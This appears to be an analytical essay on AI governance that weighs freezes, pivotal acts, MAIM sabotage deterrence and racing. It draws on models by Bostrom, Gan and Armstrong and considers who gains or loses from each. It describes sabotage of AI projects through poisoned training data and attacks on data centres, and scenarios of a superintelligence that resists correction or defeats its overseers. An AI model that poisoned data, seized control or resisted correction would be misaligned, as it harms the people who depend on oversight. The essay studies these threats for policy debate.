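Rival powers might hold each other back in AI without a formal agreement. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

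Suppose the United States starts a project to build superintelligence. China is in danger if the United States loses control of the AI, and also if it keeps control, because it could then dominate China. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would therefore sabotage the project, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. If each side expects sabotage, neither has much reason to start.

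The sabotage could begin quietly and escalate:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and find out what they are building.
2. Hackers or insiders corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the AI turns out worse than expected.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or its power supply.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre or its power plant.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

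All this relies on attack being much easier than defence. A government could bury its data centre, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could also strike during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the powers agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each would remain vulnerable to the other.

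The earlier example changes if the leading state can stop its rival's rise by sabotage, without a war, and lose only 5 in doing so. It then gets its payoff under a freeze minus 5, or between 139 and 159. This is always more than 128, the most it could get by letting its rival rise, so its threat of sabotage is believable. The rising state has no reason to begin a project that it expects to lose, and the result is something like a freeze that neither state has agreed to.

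Under MAIM, unlike in a pivotal act, the weaker state can also sabotage the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast their approach with melting all the GPUs and with attempts to monopolise superintelligence. An American company about to halt everybody else's AI development would be an obvious target for Chinese sabotage under MAIM. If deterrence worked, no actor would get far enough ahead to carry out a halt.

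The threat of attack would keep the powers from getting very far apart, but it would not make them equal. Hendrycks and his co-authors want countries to keep competing by making chips at home, building drones and adopting AI throughout their economies. But the powers would have to guess how large a lead their rivals would tolerate. A leader could advance in steps too small to justify an attack and be far ahead before anyone acted, or a nervous rival could bomb a data centre that was only running chatbots.

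Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to reduce the second risk. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and hope it will eventually give way to slow, jointly supervised development of superintelligence, with negotiated sharing of the benefits. The countries that could otherwise sabotage the project would presumably have the most say in that negotiation.

### States that cannot sabotage anyone

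Probably only nuclear powers, and perhaps some of their close allies, could take part in MAIM, because a country that disables an American data centre has to survive the American response. Spying may not be very difficult, since Hendrycks and colleagues think one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would be enough to spy on the AI projects at most companies.

Even a country with the means might not be accepted. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They compare AI chips to enriched uranium and would require sellers to obtain licences, record who receives each chip and report where it goes next. The powers that control the supply would decide which states count as pariahs. North Korea is an obvious candidate for exclusion, but it has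 nuclear weapons and, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, has stolen billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, so it may be better at sabotage than many richer countries.

Most countries, such as Indonesia and Nigeria, are neither superpowers nor pariahs. They could buy chips under licence and use AI in their hospitals and factories, but they couldn't veto anyone's AI project. If the United States and China agreed to build superintelligence together on terms that suited them, these countries could object but not stop them. A country that hosted a large American data centre might also become a target in a dispute between the two. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend putting such centres far from cities, which would reduce deaths from an attack, but the host would still lose the data centre.

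These countries would still have more bargaining power under MAIM than under the MIRI draft, because the powers would still be competing for customers and allies. A government that disliked the American terms for chips or models could ask China for better ones. Under the draft, the United States and China would set the main rules together, and a country that rejected them would have no other lawful supplier among the members. After a halt by a single executor, there might be only one supplier of advanced AI, and every other government would have to accept its terms or go without.

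## What people without power lose and keep under a freeze

Most people don't own an AI company or run a government, and they may not benefit when their country's position in the world improves. A freeze preserves things as they are, which for many people means poverty, illness or life under a dictator. AI might relieve all of these, so a freeze could withhold help from the people who need it most.

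Ordinary people have some power now because rulers need workers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse. Advanced AI could remove that need, so a freeze might protect them from becoming worse off than they are today.

### Who pays for a delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence, counting only the length and quality of their own lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

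Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if medicine kept their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%. Bostrom told a commenter that this simple model covers only life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable.

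People can also wait while safety research makes a launch less dangerous. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly risk of death now, *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch, *p* the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and *r* the rate at which research reduces that chance. In Bostrom's model, the person's life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

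years, or immediately if this number is negative.

Bostrom applies the formula to an average person with 40 years left, but it works for other people too. The table shows how long different people should want to wait if research removes 10% of the remaining danger each year.

| Years left without superintelligence | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.0 years | 12.7 years | 17.2 years |
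| 40 | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 10 | No wait | 4 months | 4.8 years |
| 5 | No wait | No wait | 1.9 years |

If the risk is 50%, a healthy young person should want to wait nearly 13 years before launch, while someone expected to live five more years should want to launch today. If the world waits nearly 13 years, the second person has about an 8% chance of living to see the launch.

The length of the wait depends on what people care about. With a 20% risk, the average person's wait grows from 8 months to 2.6 years if they discount the future by 3% a year. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated that it grows to 11 years if they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds Bostrom's case for speed abhorrent. He is 58 and more worried that AI will kill him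 before he turns 65.

Bostrom concludes that the old, the ill, the poor and the miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries because they die earlier, even though their populations are younger. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay.

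The opposite conclusion follows if a life is more or less complete at 70, because the old would have little to gain and the young would have a lot to lose. Bostrom rejects this view. He cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their last year they would trade for perfect health during the rest of it. Over two-thirds would sacrifice no more than a month.

He favours a short pause once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system. He expects each month of waiting at that point to improve safety much more than an earlier month would. A halt years before anyone else has AGI would lead to just as many deaths per month, and safety researchers would learn less from it unless the executor let them study its own AI.

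The people who decide when to end a freeze may also not be the ones it harms. Bostrom worries that if they are never very old or very ill, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and so may their successors. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but is more concerned about cases where a single dominant actor or an international body controls the timing. An executor would be such an actor. If it kept a general AI, its leaders could also get new treatments long before anyone else, giving them even less reason to hurry.

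### Who would get the cure

Bostrom assumes in his averages that everyone gets the longer life. He mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but treats this as outside the scope of his paper. One commenter objected that the rich might keep life extension for themselves, or that governments might withhold it from other countries. If the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years and no one else's life got longer, the average across 8 billion people would rise by about four and a half hours.

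That is an extreme case, and history gives some reason to expect better. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that markets and democracy can handle advanced AI much as they handled industrialisation. Wages are now far higher than when Marx predicted that industrial capitalism would end in crisis, and democratic governments built welfare states for people whom growth would otherwise have left behind. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel had enormous early advantages, but neither dominates its market today.

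Part of their explanation is that a company that hoards a valuable resource gives everyone else a reason to invent a substitute. A freeze would prevent this in AI, because nobody could build the substitute. If the executor kept the only AI that could design a cure and charged too much for the cure, no rival could build a better AI and sell a cure for less.

A freeze on AI doesn't stop all medical research, though. Bostrom accepts that progress against ageing by other means would make a longer wait worthwhile. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with a lower risk of death than they would face in 10 years at current rates. A reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such progress is, although it could change his answer considerably.

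What people lose from delay also depends on the kind of halt. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow specialised AI, which could presumably include systems that design drugs. A footnote in *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a forum post about Bostrom's paper, points out that chatbots already give valuable medical advice. People would keep that advice under a ban on new development, but would lose it if somebody melted all the GPUs.

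### Rulers who need people

A dictator depends on police to make arrests, clerks to keep files, and workers to produce the goods that pay for it all. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take power, but officers of the elite unit that was supposed to storm the Russian parliament refused. The coup collapsed within three days.

AI could weaken this protection long before it replaces everyone. Suppose a ruler needs 100,000 soldiers and police to crush a protest movement and has exactly that many, but only 60,000 would obey an order to fire. He can't crush the movement. If machines take over 40% of the work, he needs only the 60,000 who would obey. The other 40,000 can no longer stop him by refusing, even though people still do most of the work.

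The ruler also has to know who would obey, and AI could help by reading everyone's messages. Autonomous weapons let the ruler manage without the people who might disobey. In an interview with Mounk, a former US official describes a defence contract that restricted mass domestic surveillance and weapons that identify, track and kill people without human intervention. Both restrictions have since become controversial.

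Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic about democracy. One of their arguments for democracy is that its institutions let a society commit to peaceful redistribution, which makes revolution less likely. They think that this and most of their other arguments still hold with advanced AI, although institutions may need radical changes. But this argument seems to need a public that can still revolt. If machines could put down any revolution, the people in charge would have much less to fear from breaking the commitment.

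A freeze would protect ordinary people only if it came early enough. If governments could already run a police state with a few thousand loyal officials, a freeze would preserve that ability.

### Whether superintelligence would end liberal democracy

Michael Dickens argues in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026) that liberal democracy relies on a balance of power in which no individual can do too much damage. He thinks artificial superintelligence (ASI) would end that balance by default, even if it were aligned, and that it wouldn't matter much whether a democracy or a dictatorship built it.

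In his example, DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first ASI, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the ASI defeats it, and if Congress orders DARPA to hand over control, DARPA can refuse. Elections and civil rights would continue only as long as whoever controlled the ASI allowed them.

Dickens sees two possible ways out. AI might advance slowly, with so many people owning each generation that the next one can't overpower all the existing copies. Or the ASI might protect liberal democracy by refusing orders that violate people's rights. But its designers would then have to make it resist any change to that commitment, so they couldn't correct a mistake in how they had written it. It might also prevent people from ever adopting a better form of government.

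One commenter thought that DARPA would hand its ASI to the government, or that officials would take control before it was finished. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, didn't use them to take over the country. Dickens replied that DARPA was only a stand-in for whoever builds ASI first. The commenter answered that most organisations with a realistic chance of building ASI would behave the same way.

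This may well be true, but it only moves control of the ASI from the head of a programme to the head of a government. Citizens would still depend on the good intentions of whoever had it. The comparison with Oppenheimer is also weak, because he would have needed thousands of people to help him.

A better objection is that there may be several ASIs with different owners, which could watch each other. One commenter worried that an ASI could steer public opinion so well that elections would matter very little, even if it never broke a law. Others replied that rival AIs might police each other's persuasion. If no owner could defeat all the others, something like the present balance of power might survive.

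But a forcible halt would remove the rivals that might have restrained the actor that carried it out. Dickens's argument therefore applies more strongly to a pivotal act by an actor that keeps a general AI than to most other ways of stopping a dangerous race.

Another commenter suggested something like Herd's plan, in which people order a correctable AI to design an ASI that protects democracy. Someone replied that people would then have to be able to trust the first AI too.

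The commenter who defended DARPA is not American, and worried that non-Americans, who make up more than 95% of people, would have no say in what an American ASI did. Even if its controllers strictly followed the US constitution, somebody in Kenya would have no vote and no court to appeal to.

Fisher argues in *Liberty by Design* that people must change how they govern themselves before strong AI arrives, because afterwards they may no longer have the power to do so. This is a good reason for a freeze if people use the time to make those changes. For example, they could outlaw automated policing or require several branches of government to approve what an AI does. If the laws were still the same when the freeze ended, it would only have postponed the problem.

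### When only the executor stops needing people

A freeze that binds everyone therefore looks good for ordinary people. No ruler gets an AI that can replace soldiers and officials, so every ruler still needs them. But if the actor that imposes the freeze keeps a general AI system, it can eventually do without soldiers and officials, while other rulers can't. An intent-aligned AI would carry out orders that an officer might refuse, such as storming the parliament.

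If the executor is a state, its own citizens would be the first to lose their protection. Friederich's worry about a monopoly on aligned AGI applies to them as much as to foreigners. They might lose most of their influence over their country even as it became the most powerful in the world.

People in other countries could still refuse to work for their own governments, but this would achieve less. A general strike in Brazil can put pressure on the Brazilian government but does little to an executor that doesn't need Brazilian workers, and the Brazilian government may be unable to defy the executor. The executor could also lend drones and surveillance to friendly dictators, who would then stop needing their own people as well.

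At first the executor would still need people to run power stations, repair data centres and carry guns, because software can't do these things without robots. Its engineers and soldiers might have months or years to insist on limits. They would be in a much better position to do so than anyone outside, but they would also have the most to gain from staying loyal.

### Unequal access to AI agents

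AI can shift power between people well before it can replace an army. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, study what happens when people have unequal access to AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. They divide the inequality into three parts:

- Availability is whether somebody can use an agent at all, given the price, the law, their language and their skills.
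- Quality covers how capable, fast and reliable the agent is, and which outside tools and databases it can use.
- Quantity is how many agents somebody can run at once.

Sharp and colleagues argue that unequal access to AI agents differs from earlier gaps in access to technology, such as some people having computers and others not. Running many agents is more like having a staff than having a better tool. Agents can also compete directly. For example, a tenant whose agent negotiates less well than the landlord's may pay more rent.

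Agents could also make people more equal. A tenant who could never afford a lawyer might get an agent that reads the lease, fills in forms and claims benefits she didn't know about. Shoppers' agents could compare prices and spot misleading offers. Sharp and colleagues don't predict which effect will be larger, but they expect broad access to basic agents and continuing inequality in the most valuable uses.

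A freeze on capability would deal with only part of this. If the best models stopped improving and cheaper ones caught up, the gap in quality would shrink, but a rich landlord could still run a thousand agents against the tenant's one. The extra agents may not help him much, since copies of the same model tend to produce overlapping work and returns can fall sharply. A varied, well-coordinated team does better, and he is more likely to be able to afford one.

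If the executor keeps a general system, the gap in quality becomes much harder to close. Everyone else would negotiate with the executor using frozen agents, while the executor's own agents kept improving. Sharp and colleagues suggest that states might sell weaker "export versions" of their agents abroad and keep the best at home. An executor without competitors could easily do the same.

A halt that destroyed existing AI would harm some poor people more than their richer neighbours, even if the neighbours had used it far more. People with a good lawyer, doctor and accountant can manage without an AI agent, but some people use one because they have none of these and couldn't manage if it stopped working.

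### A patient, a worker and a dissident

Suppose a patient has a life expectancy of five years and is waiting for a cure that only more advanced AI could find. If her risk of death stays constant, she has about a 14% chance of surviving a ten-year freeze, and dispersed power is of little use to her if she dies before she can exercise it.

Commenters on Bostrom's paper disagreed about whether delaying AI harms people who would have benefited from it. One argued that a delay only denies them a benefit, since nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before discovering a cure. Another compared a government-imposed pause to holding a gun to a surgeon's head. A pivotal act is closer to the second case, because the executor forcibly stops people who are working on the technology. Using force would still be easier to justify if their work might have killed everyone.

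The patient may do best if the executor keeps a general AI system and shares what it discovers. A freeze that also binds the executor would be worse for her.

A worker whose job AI would replace has more reason to want a strict freeze. Say she earns $40,000 a year. Without a freeze she might lose her job, but her government might also pay every citizen $50,000 a year from the proceeds of AI. She would be better off while the payments lasted. Today she can strike if her employer cuts her wages, but once nobody needs her work, she can defend the payments only with her vote.

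A freeze wouldn't guarantee a worker's job, because companies could keep finding new uses for existing AI. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which hiring for junior jobs fell in the industries most exposed to AI, while employment of senior workers held steady or grew. Studies of the whole economy found relatively little change. If the actor that imposed the freeze kept a general AI system, it could sell the worker's services for less than it costs to employ her, and she might lose her job despite the freeze. If that actor were in another country, her government might also struggle to tax it to support her.

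More advanced agents could help a dissident living under a dictator to write leaflets and organise protests, but the regime controls the data centres and can run far more agents against her. If a freeze comes early enough, the regime still depends on officials who might leak documents and soldiers who might refuse to shoot. The dictator will also still die eventually, whereas the medical advances that would save patients could keep him in power for centuries.

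She should therefore want the executor to destroy its general system, while the patient should want the executor to keep it and use it. If the executor keeps it, her prospects will depend on the executor's relations with the regime, which she has no say in. A hostile executor might remove the dictator within days, and a friendly one might lend him a police force that never refuses an order.

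## Whether any freeze is better than a race

The patient, the worker and the dissident would each choose a different freeze, but a race that ended in human extinction would kill all of them. Anyone who wants a halt can answer the distributive argument by pointing out that extinction leaves nothing to distribute, so even the people whom a freeze treats worst should prefer it to a race. A country stuck in last place would still have its people, its land and some chance that things will change. One commenter on the idea of melting all the GPUs thought it an easy trade if most people lost nothing but their GPUs.

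This reply can hold even if the freeze is unfair and the executor isn't generous. Its supporters can accept that the executor and other incumbents gain, because everyone else gains too compared with a race that kills them. But the reply works only if the race is dangerous enough, the freeze makes things safer, there is no better alternative, and people can plan a freeze without making the race worse.

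### How dangerous the race has to be

Give extinction a value of 0 and a group's present life a value of 1. Let *F* be the value of the group's life under the freeze, *R* its value if the race ends well, and *p* the chance that the race ends in extinction. The race is then worth (1 − *p*)*R* on average, so the group should prefer the freeze when

*F* > (1 − *p*)*R*.

If *R* is positive, this means *p* must exceed 1 − *F*/*R*. Bostrom's limit of about 97% comes from the same calculation. The table uses invented values for four people.

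| Person | *F* | *R* | Should prefer the freeze if the race's risk is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient whom advanced AI would cure | 1 | 5 | above 80% |
| A worker who would live twice as well | 1 | 2 | above 50% |
| A dissident whose rulers would get automated police | 1 | 0.5 | anything, even zero |
| A citizen of a country that the executor exploits | 0.2 | 2 | above 90% |

The dissident should want the freeze even if the race were perfectly safe, because she loses even when the race goes well. The exploited citizen has as much to gain from AI as the worker does, but the freeze treats him so badly that he should prefer the race even at a 90% risk of extinction. If everyone agreed that the race carried a 70% risk of extinction, the worker and the dissident should want the freeze and the other two should want the race.

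The reply therefore works for all four only if the race is almost certain to kill everyone. Yudkowsky believes something close to this, so he can recommend a halt without asking much about who gains from it. At a 20% risk only the dissident should agree, so somebody with that estimate has to consider who gains before recommending a halt.

These people care only about their own lives. Suppose they also value the existence of future generations at 10, whether humanity survives through a freeze or through a race. The patient's threshold falls from 80% to about 27%, since 1 − 11/15 is about 0.27, and the exploited citizen's falls from 90% to 15%. This makes the reply much stronger, but it assumes that future generations do equally well either way. They probably would if the freeze ended after a few decades, but if it never ended, the exploited citizen's grandchildren would live as badly as he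 does.

### Freezes that are worse than extinction

If *F* is below 0 and *R* is above 0, no level of risk justifies the freeze, because even certain extinction would be better. The claim that any freeze is better than a race is therefore too strong. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, which discusses extremely long-lasting global regimes, notes that a truly perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or worse.

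The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2008, quoting his own chapter) gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He also warned that turning to world government to prevent global catastrophes could lead to a totalitarian one.

His 5% covers every cause, but it can illustrate how much a small chance of tyranny matters. Suppose a freeze leaves the worker's life as it is, except for a 5% chance of permanent tyranny:

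- If she values life under the tyranny at −1, the freeze is worth 0.9 to her on average, and her threshold rises from 50% to 55%.
- If she values it at −10, the freeze is worth 0.45 and her threshold is 77.5%.
- If she values it at −19, the freeze is worth nothing, and she should prefer the race unless it is certain to kill her.

Two people who agree about every probability could still disagree about the freeze if one of them thinks some lives are much worse than death. A race could also end in tyranny, which would lower *R* in the same way, so the comparison depends on whether the freeze makes tyranny more likely than the race does. A freeze imposed by an executor with a general AI and no rivals probably would, while a treaty that left every army and parliament in place might not.

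### When a freeze fails

A freeze may also carry its own risk of extinction, perhaps because somebody builds a dangerous AI in secret. If that risk is 20%, *F* loses a fifth of its value, so the worker's threshold rises from 50% to 60% and the patient's from 80% to 84%.

A freeze that collapses without doing any damage doesn't change the thresholds, because the group gets the race it would have had anyway. But a collapse that leaves the world in more danger than before can make the freeze worse than racing now. Suppose the race would kill everyone with a probability of 60%, and the freeze has a 50% chance of collapsing into a race with a 90% risk. Racing now is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to the worker, while the freeze is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.6. She should therefore prefer to race, even though the 60% risk is above her original threshold.

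Gan's model of a pause agreed between two countries shows how such a pause might fail. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply. A country that secretly resumes work gets 3.2 if it succeeds, and 1 if the other country finds out in time and starts racing too. Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have a 32% chance of catching it in time, but at that level a government that misjudged the odds and cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

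The inspections also have to improve over time, because as both countries accumulate chips, there are fewer months in which to catch a cheat. After about 19 months, adequate inspections would cost the countries more than the agreement is worth to them, whereas the pause in Plan A is supposed to last five years. Halving the cost of inspections would extend the 19 months to about 32, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

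An executor that halts its rivals by force doesn't need them to find the halt worthwhile, but the halt can still collapse, for example if a larger state seizes the executor's AI. That may be the most dangerous way for a freeze to end, since the state would have just seen what such an AI can do.

### Whether stopping makes AI safer

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give a reason to expect slower development to be safer. If developers go twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. They also point out that much safety research tries to find out whether an AI is dangerous, which is of little use if competition keeps developers from stopping when the answer is yes.

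In Gan's scenario, catastrophe has a probability of 80% if both countries race at full speed. A 12-month joint pause, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. Ignoring losses from the delay itself, a group should accept the 12-month pause even if the terms were so unequal that it ended up with little more than a quarter of what it would have got from a successful race.

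These figures depend on Gan's assumption that the danger from both countries ends when the first finishes developing its AI. This could happen, for example, because the winner intervenes defensively to stop the other's programme, which would be a pivotal act. If each country instead has to get through the dangerous period separately, the 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79%. The joint pause is therefore most useful in this scenario as preparation for a halt, and whoever carries out that halt will have the advantages the pause was meant to deny any one country.

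#### Belrose's objection

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that stopping could make AI more dangerous and concentrate power. Alignment researchers learn by testing ideas on real systems and correcting what goes wrong. A pause would limit them to the systems that existed when it began, which at the time meant GPT-4. She thought that researchers had already experienced something like a pause before 2020, when they had no general AI to study, and that much of their theoretical work from those years had not proved useful.

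Meanwhile the chips would keep improving. The computing power that a given amount of money buys had been doubling about every two and a half years, so it would be 16 times as great after a ten-year pause and 256 times as great after twenty. Developers could use all of this unused computing power, called an overhang, as soon as the pause ended. AI might then improve in a sudden jump rather than in small steps, leaving one or a few systems far more powerful than all the others. Nobody would have time to correct their mistakes, and whoever owned them would have immense power.

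If she is right, a freeze meant to prevent a dangerous concentration of power could produce one. The least careful researchers might also move to countries without a pause. As those countries caught up, growing political pressure to resume would limit how long the pause could last and make governments unlikely to lift it gradually, which would be the safest way to end it.

Belrose expected a pause in which some Western countries stopped training larger models while the rest of the world continued and everyone kept improving chips. A worldwide halt that also covered chips would avoid most of these problems, but she opposed that too, because she thought the institutions needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. A commenter on the essay called this a scary false alternative. People had raised the same fear about controlling nuclear weapons, and the world contained them fairly well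 without a global dictatorship.

The nuclear comparison is useful but limited. Inspectors can control enriched uranium without watching what people do on their computers. Large data centres may be almost as easy to find as enriched uranium, but if better algorithms eventually let people build dangerous AI on a few ordinary machines, inspectors would have to watch far more people.

#### Testing the overhang

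Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when an overhang makes things worse. The model has two kinds of danger. One comes from using an AI of a given ability, and it grows with every month of use. The other comes from each step to a more capable AI, however quickly developers take it.

Suppose a developer pauses for a year and learns nothing about safety. The pause adds a year of exposure to the AI it already has, but the developer then has more computing power, so it passes through the later, more dangerous levels of AI faster. If the pause comes at the start of an 18-month period of rapid progress, the time saved at dangerous levels outweighs the extra year, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to just over 70%. If the pause begins after about month 13, the existing AI is already so dangerous that the pause raises the risk.

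An overhang can therefore reduce the danger, which is the opposite of what Belrose feared. But the result assumes that moving through a step twice as fast does not make that step more dangerous. Belrose's main point was that it does, since people have less time to notice and correct mistakes. The calculation doesn't refute her, because the disagreement is about that assumption.

How people use the time also matters a great deal. Gan tried ten assumptions about how safety research works. A pause that moved the freed computing power into safety research lowered the chance of catastrophe under all ten, by 21 to 68 percentage points. Some other ways of slowing down raised the risk when safety research achieved nothing. For example, making companies do their research with an older model than their latest one added nearly 17 points, because it made the wait longest when the AI was most dangerous.

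#### The argument since 2023

In reply to Belrose, one commenter doubted that an overhang would be large because nobody had yet spent a billion dollars on training a language model, which suggested that the price of chips wasn't what held developers back. That is hard to maintain now that the biggest American technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing clusters. But the objection about GPT-4 is also weaker now, since researchers would have far more capable AI to study if development stopped today.

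*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies to a more recent critic, Leicht, who argues that the present situation is unusually good because there is very little overhang, several developers are competing, and liberal democracies control the chip supply chain. He thinks that if the world paused and restarted later, it would probably be in a worse position. He also expects politicians to choose a "second best" pause, in which one country pauses alone and without export controls, and he considers this worse than no pause.

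According to the reply, Leicht treats a pause as another draw from a fixed set of possible futures. This criticism is fair if people use the pause to build institutions or learn how to align AI, because that improves the set. It is much less persuasive if they only wait.

A forcible halt avoids some of these problems and makes others worse. An executor that destroys its rivals' chips leaves them with no overhang, and a worldwide halt leaves no country for the careless researchers to move to. But Leicht wants to keep several competing developers, and an executor would eliminate them immediately. If the executor also kept improving its own AI, it would already have the kind of lead that Belrose feared would appear when a pause ended.

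### Alternatives to a freeze and a race

Suppose the exploited citizen agrees that the race has a 95% chance of killing him, so the freeze is better. He then has a reason to accept the freeze if nothing else is available, but he could still ask for a fairer one. People negotiating with an executor may never get to ask, since the executor can present its own terms and extinction as the only options.

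In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests that many institutions make the change together instead. His example is an "AI immune system" for the internet. Computers everywhere would become much more secure, and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. One group might design these devices, another build them, and each country install its own.

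If one company imposed all this on everyone, it would be a pivotal act. If many states and companies each did part of it, Critch would call it a pivotal process. He thinks this would be safer, because the world would change a piece at a time and nobody would have to fear one group's plans for everyone else. It would also divide control of enforcement among many owners, so no executor would gain a large advantage.

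Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the plan sounded less frightening than his own only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He suspected that a world dictatorship would have to run the pulse devices. He had chosen to write about burning all the GPUs so that nobody could miss how frightening such plans are.

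Other readers had practical doubts. A system able to recognise rogue AI would probably be complicated enough for a rogue AI to hack. One reader thought a pulse device would in practice be something like a missile with a small explosive, and wondered what would happen if an American system detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. These objections show that spreading the work among many institutions doesn't remove the need for force, or for somebody to decide what happens when a country refuses, though they don't rule out every shared process.

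#### Which is more likely to succeed

A commenter on Critch's earlier post argued that one actor is far more likely to succeed than many. Governments haven't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though people understand plagues and no major industry depends on the research, so an AI company that demonstrated frightening abilities would be unlikely to persuade every major government to act. The commenter thought aiming for a single act raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for others' reactions.

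Another commenter found the single act just as implausible, because a team that had to defeat or win over every government would more or less have to become a world government. An AI that could do that safely might be no easier to build than one that people could trust with everything.

A single act that is a hundred times as likely to succeed as a shared process isn't always the better choice for people who would lose from it. Suppose the single act has a 10% chance of success, the shared process has a 0.1% chance, and the race continues unchanged if the attempt fails. The exploited citizen gets 0.2 if the single act succeeds and 1 if the shared process does. The table shows how much each attempt is worth to him, compared with letting the race continue.

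| Race's chance of causing extinction | Attempt at a single act | Attempt at a shared process |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.08 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.02 | 0.0006 |
| 95% | 0.01 | 0.0009 |

At a 95% risk, the commenter is right, and the single act is worth about eleven times as much to him as the shared process. If the risk is 80%, he should prefer the shared process, even though it almost certainly won't work, because the single act would leave him worse off if it succeeded. The commenter compared the two plans only by how much they reduce the chance of extinction, which is a reasonable test for humanity as a whole but doesn't determine what each group should want.

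Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also want governments to cooperate, with inspections and penalties such as sanctions for breaking the rules. They are less sure about mutual sabotage, which might gain some time but couldn't stop people from inventing better algorithms and chips. If data centres became too secure to hack, governments could threaten them only with missiles.

### How plans for a halt affect the race

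So far we have assumed that the race is equally risky whatever anyone plans. Critch's main objection in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* is that planning a pivotal act makes the race more dangerous, even if nobody carries it out.

An AI company that intends to shut down all the others has to hire people who are willing to destroy other companies' property. These employees will find it hard to cooperate with outsiders, and they may stop trusting each other as the company grows. In his second post, Critch imagines a chief executive wondering whether a developer will slip out with a thumb drive and use the AI against the company. Staff will also change jobs and talk, so rival companies will learn that losing the race could mean an attack on their own computers, and they will cut corners to win. Once the company has a powerful AI, its staff will want to use it before anyone can stop them.

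*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

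A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Let *n* be the number of teams and *s* the safety level they all choose, and suppose that skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*. In the simplest version, nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team decides whether to cut its safety level by a small amount *ε* as follows:

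1. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*.
2. Winning instead of a rival is worth *e* if the AI works, which has a probability of *s*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*.
3. The team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by *ε*, so it loses *ε*/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), where *s* is the level of safety, *e* is enmity, *n* is the number of teams, and *μ* is how much skill matters relative to recklessness. The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. The danger therefore rises with enmity and the number of teams, and falls as skill matters more.

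The table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to five teams, with *μ* set at 1 for illustration.

| What teams know about skill | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 54% | 72% | 83% |
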